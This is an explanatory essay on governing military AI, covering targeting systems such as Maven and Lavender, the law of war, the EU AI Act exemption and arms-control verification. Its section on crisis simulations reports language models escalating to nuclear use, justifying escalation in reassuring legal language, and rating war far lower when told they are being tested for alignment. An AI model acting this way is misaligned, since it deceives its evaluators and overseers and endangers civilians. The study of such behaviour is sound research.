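# Governing military AI beyond autonomous weapons: objections to acting in advance and three approaches

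## Military uses of AI and the rules that apply to them

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from software that orders spare parts to software that guides a missile. Much of it has no connection with weapons. It also predates the current wave of AI. In the late 1980s the United States developed the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which planned the transport of people and supplies (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, *Code, Command, and Conflict*, 2025). The range of uses has since grown. Machine learning lets armed forces process more imagery and signals than any staff of analysts could, and general-purpose language models, which a government can license from a company, make such tools available to states that could not build their own.

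The boundaries of military AI are unclear because armed forces do different jobs in different countries. Some police borders, fight organised crime or deliver aid after earthquakes, while others keep strictly to defence. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, treats this variety as a fact that any international rule must allow for.

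### Six uses, sorted by force and by authority

Military uses of AI can be roughly sorted by whether the system takes part in lethal force and by how much of the decision people leave to the machine.

Logistics is the military use of AI furthest from the fighting. A program predicts which truck engines will fail next month and sends parts in advance. It can do this with little supervision, since a wrong guess usually wastes only time and money. Intelligence analysis is closer to the fighting. In 2017 the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven, which used neural networks to recognise and classify objects in large amounts of battlefield sensor data. People decide what the software's labels mean.

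When AI recommends targets, it becomes part of the process that leads to a strike. Militaries usually use decision-support systems for this, which analyse data and offer assessments or recommendations for a human to act on. Formally, the human still makes every decision. Mishra and colleagues give the examples of Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which draw on satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage to help Israeli forces find targets.

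Militaries can delegate much more to AI in cyber operations. A defensive program may monitor a military network, detect an intruder and disconnect the affected computers before anyone has read the alert. Offensive programs search for ways into the other side's systems, and the damage can reach civilians who depend on the same power grid or hospital network.

In nuclear early warning, software might search satellite and radar data for signs of a missile launch and alert the officers on duty. It would not fire weapons or formally make decisions, but a false alarm could reach leaders who have only minutes to respond, so the two questions are a poor guide to how much is at stake. Persi Paoli and colleagues caution that secrecy makes any detailed account of AI in nuclear command partly speculative. Several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to use AI in nuclear decision-making,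 and in December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI.

Autonomous weapons lie at the far end on both questions. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The standard example is a warship's close-in defence gun, which detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it on. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, also counts some loitering munitions, which circle over an area and wait for a target to appear. It counts mines as well, although a mine contains no AI. Autonomous weapons and military AI therefore overlap, but neither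 category contains the other.

The distinction between weapons that decide and tools that advise is less clear than it looks. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* points out that the same target-recognition software can control a weapon directly or display a suggestion to an officer. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence in the Military* warns that a software update or a change in doctrine may turn an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one after purchase. It also describes how a human can remain in place but stop contributing to the decision. People under stress tend to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, which is called automation bias, and an officer who approves strikes based only on the system's output becomes a "human rubber stamp". How much authority has passed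 to the machine therefore depends on how much time the officer has, what other information the officer can see, and how often officers reject the system's suggestions, none of which is evident from its technical design.

### Why diplomacy started with autonomous weapons

International talks on military AI have focused mostly on autonomous weapons. They began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons which cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and a group of governmental experts has led them since 2017, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The choice of forum explains much of this focus, because a weapons treaty is an awkward place to discuss uses such as maintenance scheduling, and the group's mandate covers only "lethal autonomous weapons systems",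 the UN's term.

Precedent probably helped focus debate on autonomous weapons. States had restricted particular weapons before, and they agreed to ban blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. Autonomous weapons also raised a moral worry that was easy to state and that inventory software does not raise. The UN Secretary-General, in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), calls machines with the power and discretion to kill "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant".

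*The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), an episode from the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, attributes the focus on autonomous weapons partly to the expert group's own debates, which continued while armed forces were hurriedly adopting AI for intelligence and targeting support. Governments built up expertise on the subject the meetings covered. In 2024, 73 states replied to the Secretary-General's request for views on autonomous weapons, compared with 31 when he asked about other military uses of AI a year later. Bruun and colleagues infer that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons. Military AI more broadly has drawn more attention since 2023, and the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on it in December 2024.

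The idea of meaningful human control came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. It is a proposed requirement that humans keep real, informed influence over the use of force. Its supporters wanted a person who understands the situation to judge whether an attack is lawful, someone to be answerable if it is not, and no machine to decide on its own who dies. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Frank Sauer argues for writing the requirement into binding law. He concedes that this is hard, partly because it needs new diplomatic language and partly because states do not like to give up the military value of autonomy.

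Opponents say that nobody has defined the phrase well enough to apply it, and some fear that it would hamper legitimate research. In 2025 many states in the expert group moved towards a looser wording, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", reasoning that a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town. Its legal standing is still disputed. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that the law of war already implicitly requires such control. The United States regards control and judgment as useful for complying with the law but does not accept that the law requires them.

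The idea of human control, however it is worded, concerns the use of force, so it offers little guidance on cyber tools, supply programs or early-warning systems. Even where it applies, an officer who approves a system's recommendations without examining them can formally meet the requirement while defeating its purpose.

### The law that already applies

No global treaty specifically regulates military AI, but existing international law still applies to states that use it. A 2024 UN General Assembly resolution affirms that this law applies at every stage of an AI system's life, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Two bodies of law matter most.

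The UN Charter governs when a state may use force at all. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force against another state. The two exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack, under Article 51, and action that the Security Council has authorised. The same rules apply when an attack began with a software recommendation.

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs how the parties fight once an armed conflict exists, whoever started it. Three of its principles come up repeatedly.

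- **Distinction** requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- **Precautions** require constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call the attack off if the facts change.

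Applying each of these rules requires a judgement about a particular situation, and machines handle some of these judgements far better than others. A warship or a military radar is a military objective by its nature, and a sensor can identify it by its shape or signal. An apartment building becomes a military objective only through its use or intended use, for example as a command post, and the signs of that use depend on local context and are easy to misread. People are harder still to judge, because a soldier who surrenders or falls wounded gains protection at that moment. This pattern fits the ICRC's observation that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent.

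Proportionality is hard to automate for another reason. Some armed forces already use software to estimate how many civilians a strike would harm, but the law also requires a judgement about whether that number is excessive for the particular military gain, and no data set contains the answer. The ICRC does not object to such tools, and suggests building some specifically to protect people, for instance by tracking where civilians are or recognising protective emblems. But it insists that the legal duty falls on the humans who use the system.

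The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. On the ICRC's reading of the law, commanders must therefore satisfy themselves beforehand that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. They can feasibly do this for a weapon that is active for an hour over empty sea, but hardly for one that is active for a week over a city. States party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also carry out a legal review of any new weapon.

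Of the six uses, this law most constrains autonomous weapons and target recommendation, because it regulates attacks most heavily. It constrains maintenance forecasts much less, and neither the Charter nor the law of war sets an acceptable error rate for early-warning systems. The Secretary-General's report acknowledges that important questions remain open about how the law applies, even where it clearly does.

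### The gap in civilian AI law

The drafters of most civilian AI rules chose to leave out armed forces. The clearest case is the European Union's AI Act, which Sasha Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, considers the most comprehensive AI law so far. Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to AI systems in so far as anyone, whether a ministry or a private company, markets or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The 2026 amendments left this exemption unchanged.

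The EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and Recital 24, part of the law's explanatory preamble, explains how this works. If a company sells video-analysis software only to the army, the Act does not apply. If it sells the same product to the police as well, the company must comply with the Act, although the army's own use stays exempt. An army that adopts a purely civilian product is also exempt, but if the police borrow a purely military system, the Act applies to that use. The boundary will cause arguments, and a post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum, highlights the difficulty of telling national security, which is exempt, from public security, which is not.

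The recital justifies the exemption partly on the ground that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force and other military activities. This argument is fair for lethal force but weaker for the other activities. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk civilian systems to manage risks, check their training data, keep records and design for human oversight. International law has no comparable list of requirements for military software. It regulates what armed forces do and largely lets each state decide how to build and test the software.

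The UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance are also limited to non-military uses. National policy covers part of the gap. In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five principles for its AI, one of which calls for a way to deactivate systems that cause unintended consequences. But a government can change its own policy quickly. A 2023 executive order reinforced those principles, but President Trump revoked it in 2025.

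### Three tests: lawful, stabilising, safe

In *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI* (2019), Matthijs Maas writes that rules should keep military AI "lawful, ethical, stabilizing, and safe". Lawfulness, effect on stability, and safety can each serve as a test of a system in a given use. The ethical aim is harder to turn into a test because states disagree about the moral premises, and much of the practical dispute over human judgement comes up under the law anyway.

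A use of military AI is *lawful* if it complies with the law of war. It is *stabilising* if it does not raise the risk of war or escalation, even if it does not make peace more likely. The danger comes largely from speed and error. States told the United Nations that AI could shorten the time for decisions and lead to miscalculation, or that a technical failure could cause unintended escalation.

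A system is *safe* if it behaves as intended and, when it fails, its operators notice and can stop it before the damage spreads. Persi Paoli and colleagues observe that a system that met the standard in a desert may not work as well in snow. War makes this problem worse because the enemy deliberately changes its behaviour, which puts the training data out of date.

A military use of AI can be lawful and safe but still destabilizing. Suppose a state builds software that finds a rival's mobile nuclear missile launchers in satellite images. The use is lawful, because the launchers are clearly military objectives and looking at them is not an attack. It is also safe, because the software rarely errs and analysts check its output. But the rival now has to fear losing its launchers in a first strike, which gives it a new reason to fire its missiles in a crisis before they can be destroyed.

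## How technical change weakens rules on military AI

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not restrain software that finds mobile missile launchers, because that software does not attack anything. In *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI*, Matthijs Maas argued in 2019 that even if states agreed to keep meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and fully honoured the agreement, the technology might bypass it, because armed forces stood to gain many other troublesome capabilities from AI.

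### Direct and indirect disruption

Maas distinguishes two ways in which a new capability can disrupt existing law. In direct disruption, the capability fits no legal category. Legal duties depend on categories such as "weapon" or "attack", so if nobody can tell whether a new system belongs to one of them, it is unclear which duties apply. In indirect disruption, the categories still work, but circumstances have changed. The new capability may shift the risks, so that the rule guards against a danger that is no longer the main one. It may also change the incentives or values of the states that develop it, so that they no longer want a rule they once accepted.

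A hypothetical treaty might require a human to approve every attack by an armed drone. Software that draws up the list of targets hours before take-off would disrupt it directly, because the treaty regulates approvals and does not cover target lists. If drones became so cheap that states kept thousands of them in the air near a disputed border, humans would still approve each attack, but the greater danger would be a collision or a misread manoeuvre that starts a war. If an enemy learned to jam the radio link between drone and operator, a state that waited for human approval would lose its drones and start looking for a way out of the treaty. Better drafting could bring target lists under the rules, but it could not make a government keep its promise once that meant losing battles.

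A rule can also fail because it relies on a fixed number. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas mentions the threshold at which US rules treated a computer as a supercomputer. It rose from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2001, after six revisions. The category remained clear, but officials had to keep raising the threshold because ordinary computers kept reaching it.

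The 2025 book that gives this example, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, widens the argument from military AI to AI in general. According to LawAI's abstract of the book, states have to govern AI with tools that AI may itself alter. According to *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026), the book sets out three forms of such disruption: development, displacement and destruction. Development means that AI opens gaps or grey areas that force the law to evolve. Displacement means that AI automates or replaces an established legal practice. In an armed force, this might happen if a score on a screen replaced a legal adviser's assessment of a strike.

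Destruction means that AI helps to erode a legal regime altogether. This can happen when the law cannot adapt because political interests block the change or existing concepts do not fit. Rayón-Viña's example is cyberweapons, which lack clear physical signatures. It can also happen deliberately, when someone uses AI to exploit the weaknesses of multilateral institutions.

The two schemes overlap. A capability that fits no category creates a gap that could make the law develop, but whether the law develops or decays depends a good deal on what states want by then. Displacement is harder to place in the 2019 scheme, because a rule may keep its wording and its clear categories while software takes over the judgement that its drafters expected a person to make.

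### Targeting software without a category

Decision-support systems for targeting are the clearest case of direct disruption in current use. A human approves the strike, so they are not autonomous weapons. Because they destroy nothing themselves, it is unclear whether they count as weapons, and how far the law of war applies to them is disputed. Yet they do more than a map or binoculars, because they propose attacks. An armed force can therefore automate most of the work that leads up to a strike without using autonomous weapons, the only category that states are negotiating about.

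Israel has acknowledged the existence and purpose of one such system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew). In November 2023 the Israeli military wrote on its website that the system uses AI to produce targets at a fast pace. It said that the system gives a recommendation to an analyst, and that the aim is for the recommendation to fully match the analyst's own identification.

The facts about Lavender are more contested. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The report alleged that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military replied that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is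 one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The figures depend on the accounts of the officers, who spoke anonymously.

Both sides could be describing the same program. A system that cross-references phone records, movements and contacts, and ranks the results, is both a database and a machine that suggests whom to kill. Much of the public argument has been about which description is right, because people expect different duties to follow from each, and no agreed legal category settles the matter.

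The US military's Maven Smart System shows how one product can move from one category of military AI to another. The original Project Maven labelled objects in sensor data, while the current system, which Palantir powers, combines intelligence with command and control. The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A Pentagon official told a conference in September that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Rules written for the image-labelling tool of 2017 would have covered little of how staffs use the current system to run a war.

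That war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first-day figure, which Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) credits to *The Washington Post*, averages one target about every 86 seconds. Many teams work in parallel, and planners may have prepared much of the opening list months earlier, so this average does not show how long anyone took to decide on a target. The totals also do not separate targets that the software proposed from targets that it only helped to process.

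The US military has presented the speed of AI-assisted decisions as an advantage. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped leaders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. According to O'Connor, it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations. Press reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its own investigation, so it is not publicly known whether Maven put the school on a target list or failed to take it off one. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*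 that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, a term that refers to weapons, although the failure may have been in record-keeping.

Armed forces made such mistakes long before AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error under pressure. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up these errors if it merely copies existing tasks. Lewis cares less about whether a human or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the results afterwards. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early AI targeting in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, and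 reported that harm rose after its introduction. The software may not have caused the rise, since a campaign can intensify for other reasons, but the finding counts against the assumption that better data processing spares civilians by itself.

Critics have responded by extending the old category. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that the speed of targeting makes it harder to ensure meaningful human control over what forces strike, because operators have so little time to review each package of intelligence. Applying meaningful human control to Maven means asking how closely operators must review the intelligence before their approval counts as a decision.

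### Crisis advice from language models

Indirect disruption is harder to observe, because the rule appears to be working. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those commitments address machines that launch missiles, but not language models that draft the options staff present to a president. If staffs adopt such models, part of the risk moves from the launch decision to the advice behind it, while every government can still keep its commitment.

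Researchers have tested how bad that advice might be by letting models play out crises. An early study, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of rival nations. They could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear moves were rare, though most of the models made some. The most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one that had not been trained on human feedback, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions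 and avoid harmful answers. This suggested that ordinary safety training might solve much of the problem.

The results in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) make this look optimistic. Payne set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They chose from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options, while Payne scored the options on a scale that went up to 1,000. To imitate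 accidents, the program occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one and told only the side that had made the original move.

At least one side reached the level of battlefield nuclear use, which Payne set at 450, in 95% of the games. In 76% a side reached the level of threatening a strategic strike, at 850. The models differed considerably:

| Model | Games at or above battlefield nuclear use | Games at or above a strategic nuclear threat | Games that reached all-out nuclear war |
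|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's figure in the last column needs a correction because in both games it represents, the model had chosen a lower rung before the accident rule pushed it to the top. Gemini's single all-out war was deliberate. None of the models chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

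For anyone writing rules, the most useful result is that GPT-5.2 was much less cautious when games had a deadline. It won none of the games without a time limit and reached the battlefield-use level in 17% of them. When games ended on a fixed turn, it reached that level every time and won 75%. An evaluator who had tested only the open-ended games would have passed the model as restrained.

Some of this severity comes from the game's rules. Each turn, the side that escalates more gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gains enough territory wins. Players who concede therefore lose ground, so it is not very surprising that none did. The 95% figure may also overstate nuclear use, because the escalation ladder places a threat of strategic attack above a battlefield strike, and a model that only made the threat would still count toward the figure. Payne acknowledges that the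 deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully isolated, and that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

Jensen and colleagues used a very different design and got much lower figures. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts, and asked each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. Each question stood alone, with a fixed set of options and no territory to win. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers but threatened it in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. The gap between these figures and Payne's is a reason not to quote either as the rate at which AI "goes nuclear". Models probably behave differently over a long contest than on a single question, and the two studies tested mostly different models.

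The benchmark's more worrying finding is that models are inconsistent. All five runs of the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Answers also varied by country. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and the researchers avoid calling it bias.

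Other experiments had similar results. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and eight models all escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. In one game, a model playing the United States reached the highest escalation score while justifying its moves in legal and institutional language, with few outright lies. An officer who skimmed only its reasons, and not its actions, might have been reassured. The language of the prompt can also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

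Another difficulty with testing is that models may respond differently when told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin 2026), twenty models rated how willing they would be to start a war, from 0 to 100, in 32 scenarios. Half of the 12,800 prompts opened with an extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. This sentence lowered the average rating from about 21 to about 7, and all twenty models moved in the same direction. The chance of success weighed most for 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties weighed most for 12 with it, largely because the models gave less weight to success, not because they all gave more weight to civilians. Chupilkin does not take this as proof of deception. But if an armed force buys a model based on its results in an openly labelled safety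 test, the model may behave differently in use.

It is doubtful how well these results predict what real commanders would do. A president in a crisis has advisers, allies and a family who live near the targets, and Payne suggests that fear may be part of the reason nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) did compare human experts with models, in a wargame between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest, and the models could not reproduce the effect of the players' backgrounds and preferences.

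These experiments are a better guide to what a model might advise, but a limited one. A system in military use would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and might behave differently from the bare model. The results also go out of date quickly. By the time Chupilkin ran the war-rating test in August 2026, developers had released successors to all three of Payne's models. None of these experiments has yet shown that a model's advice changes what a person decides, a question Jensen and colleagues leave to future work. The case for indirect disruption therefore rests on a risk rather than a demonstrated effect. Commitments on human control were a sensible answer to automated launch, but they do not address how decisions might be influenced by a model's advice, which looks unstable whenever researchers measure it.

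### Changed incentives

A capability may also change what states want, and a current example is the reorganisation of the US military. On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). It is meant to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across all the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Each service will also create a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

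Under an internal memo of 30 November, the new headquarters, led by a four-star officer, should reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Before then, the services are to receive direction on robotics career fields, and the Pentagon is to discuss special purchasing powers with Congress. A new combatant command requires legislation. If Congress passes none, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

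None of this breaks a rule, but it makes some officers' promotions, some budgets and some suppliers' income depend on unmanned warfare. The memo says the command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on stopping a drone than the drone cost. A rule that required a trained person to supervise each drone closely would work against that mission by making every drone more expensive. If states agreed on such a rule after 2027, the United States would have an institution with good reasons to oppose it.

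There are reasons for caution about this prediction. The command does not exist yet, and many unmanned systems have a remote pilot and are not autonomous weapons. A single headquarters could make restraint easier by giving the Pentagon one place to set standards for testing and training. The United States also disputed that the law requires human control well before anyone proposed the command, so the command could entrench that position but did not cause it.

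Values may be shifting along with incentives. In January 2026 Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy, and Feldstein argues that leaders have since confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A government that measures success by targets struck will regard any pause for review as a loss. The war in Iran has not supported that view so far. By July, Cooper had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to sources cited by Axios, but Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November. Such disappointment could make commanders more willing to slow down, or it could lead them to seek faster software. Rayón-Viña's main criticism of Maas's book is that it gives little detail on why those who benefit from speed or secrecy would accept limits on either, and that criticism applies here.

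## The objection that governing in advance is not feasible

Anticipatory governance means making rules before a technology is mature or widely used. Lawyers call this *ex ante* regulation when it applies to weapons that do not yet exist or that armies have hardly used in battle. Some critics say this cannot work because nobody can foresee a technology well enough to write a sensible rule for it. Others say that nobody could check whether states obeyed the rule, or that governments will not accept limits until people have seen the harm. A particular use of military AI may face one of these problems but not the others.

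### Foreseeing the technology

David Collingridge described the problem of foresight in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could steer it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses, careers and habits depend on the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive. For example, an army that has just bought its first targeting program could drop it within weeks. Once the army has retrained its staff around the program, giving it up is far harder, though by then the army knows much more about the program's mistakes.

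A rule that states write too early can turn out too narrow. In 1899 they banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas. At Ypres in 1915 the German army released chlorine from canisters. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) consider this technically permitted. Drafters can also overrate a danger. In 1899 states also banned expanding bullets in war, but police forces now use them widely because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit a bystander.

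Other early rules required crews to do things they could not do safely. Under maritime law, a submarine had to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew on board before sinking the ship. Germany at first tried to comply in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. Governments had correctly guessed that gas, submarines and aircraft would cause great suffering, but their rules depended on details of how armies would use these weapons, and they got those details wrong.

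One remedy is to put fewer technical details into the rule. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on a laser's power. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a longer study by the same two researchers for CNAS, a Washington think tank, concludes that pre-emptive rules work better when they address a weapon's purpose. This approach helps less with targeting software, because carefully and carelessly designed programs have the same lawful purpose of finding military targets.

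Lamberth and Scharre also list pre-emptive rules that succeeded. States have agreed not to use biological weapons, turn the environment into a weapon, place nuclear weapons on the seabed or in space, or build military bases in Antarctica or on the moon. This record is less encouraging than it looks. Most of these rules covered a whole place or class of weapon, so the drafters had little to forecast, and some banned things that few armed forces had much use for, such as bases on the moon.

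For some military AI, foresight is no longer the main problem. US staffs already rely on the Maven Smart System, so a government that wanted to regulate such software could study its record. The obstacle is the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of changing a technology once people rely on it. Language models that advise leaders in a crisis are probably still at the early stage. Lamberth and Scharre see advantages and drawbacks in acting at that stage. Armed forces give up a weapon more easily before their defence depends on it, but they are also reluctant to renounce a technology that might prove decisive, and many of them believe that AI will.

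### Checking compliance

A state cannot check compliance with a rule unless it knows what the rule forbids. "No gas" was a clear rule, but "no AI" would not be, because engineers disagree about which programs count as AI. CNAS compares a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states giving up industrialisation. Those states did regulate particular products of industry, such as explosive bullets and submarines, so a workable rule on AI would have to name a particular use. Someone would then have to check whether armed forces were obeying it.

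Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why it is difficult to limit even tanks and missiles. States spend about 2.2% of the world's output on their armed forces, and rivals could often keep the same balance of power at lower cost if both built less. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

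Their mathematical model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. If the watching state relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal can hold when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

This version leaves out the discounting of future gains. λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is what the cheater gains from success, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most the cheater can lose, since the watching state can reward good behaviour out of S and stop once it discovers the cheating. The right side is what the cheater expects to gain. If cheating would bring a large advantage quickly, monitoring has to be very good to deter it.

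Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how best to attack it. Monitoring must therefore be close enough to expose cheating, but not so close that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Without it, two states in their model could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

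Coe and Vaynman look for the trade-off in three historical periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of the time limited only large warships, which spies could count without being granted access.

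During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could observe from outside. They rarely accepted inspections, and only when both thought the inspectors would learn little beyond whether the other side was complying. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but Coe and Vaynman chose them partly for variety, and the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending, since many other things divided these rivals.

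Whether a technology suits inspection depends partly on its civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) separate two features usually grouped as "dual use". The first is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one. Battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors at a drone factory can learn a good deal about a country's other drones and its industry, whereas inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about the country's tanks.

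They sorted 24 weapon technologies by these features and wrote case studies of 29 episodes to see what happened when states tried to limit them.

| | Few military and civilian uses | Many military and civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Inspections risk exposing too much, but limited monitoring often suffices: warships, aircraft |
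| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Cheating is hard to spot, but states can tolerate close inspections: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, most space weapons |

States failed to agree on limits for almost every technology in the dead zone. The pattern fits the theory, but the most favourable group contains only two cases, and the researchers had to use their own judgment to score each technology as high or low. Technologies can also move between groups. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, when military rockets still looked much like space launchers. By the 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while civilian rockets launched from open pads, and agreements became easier.

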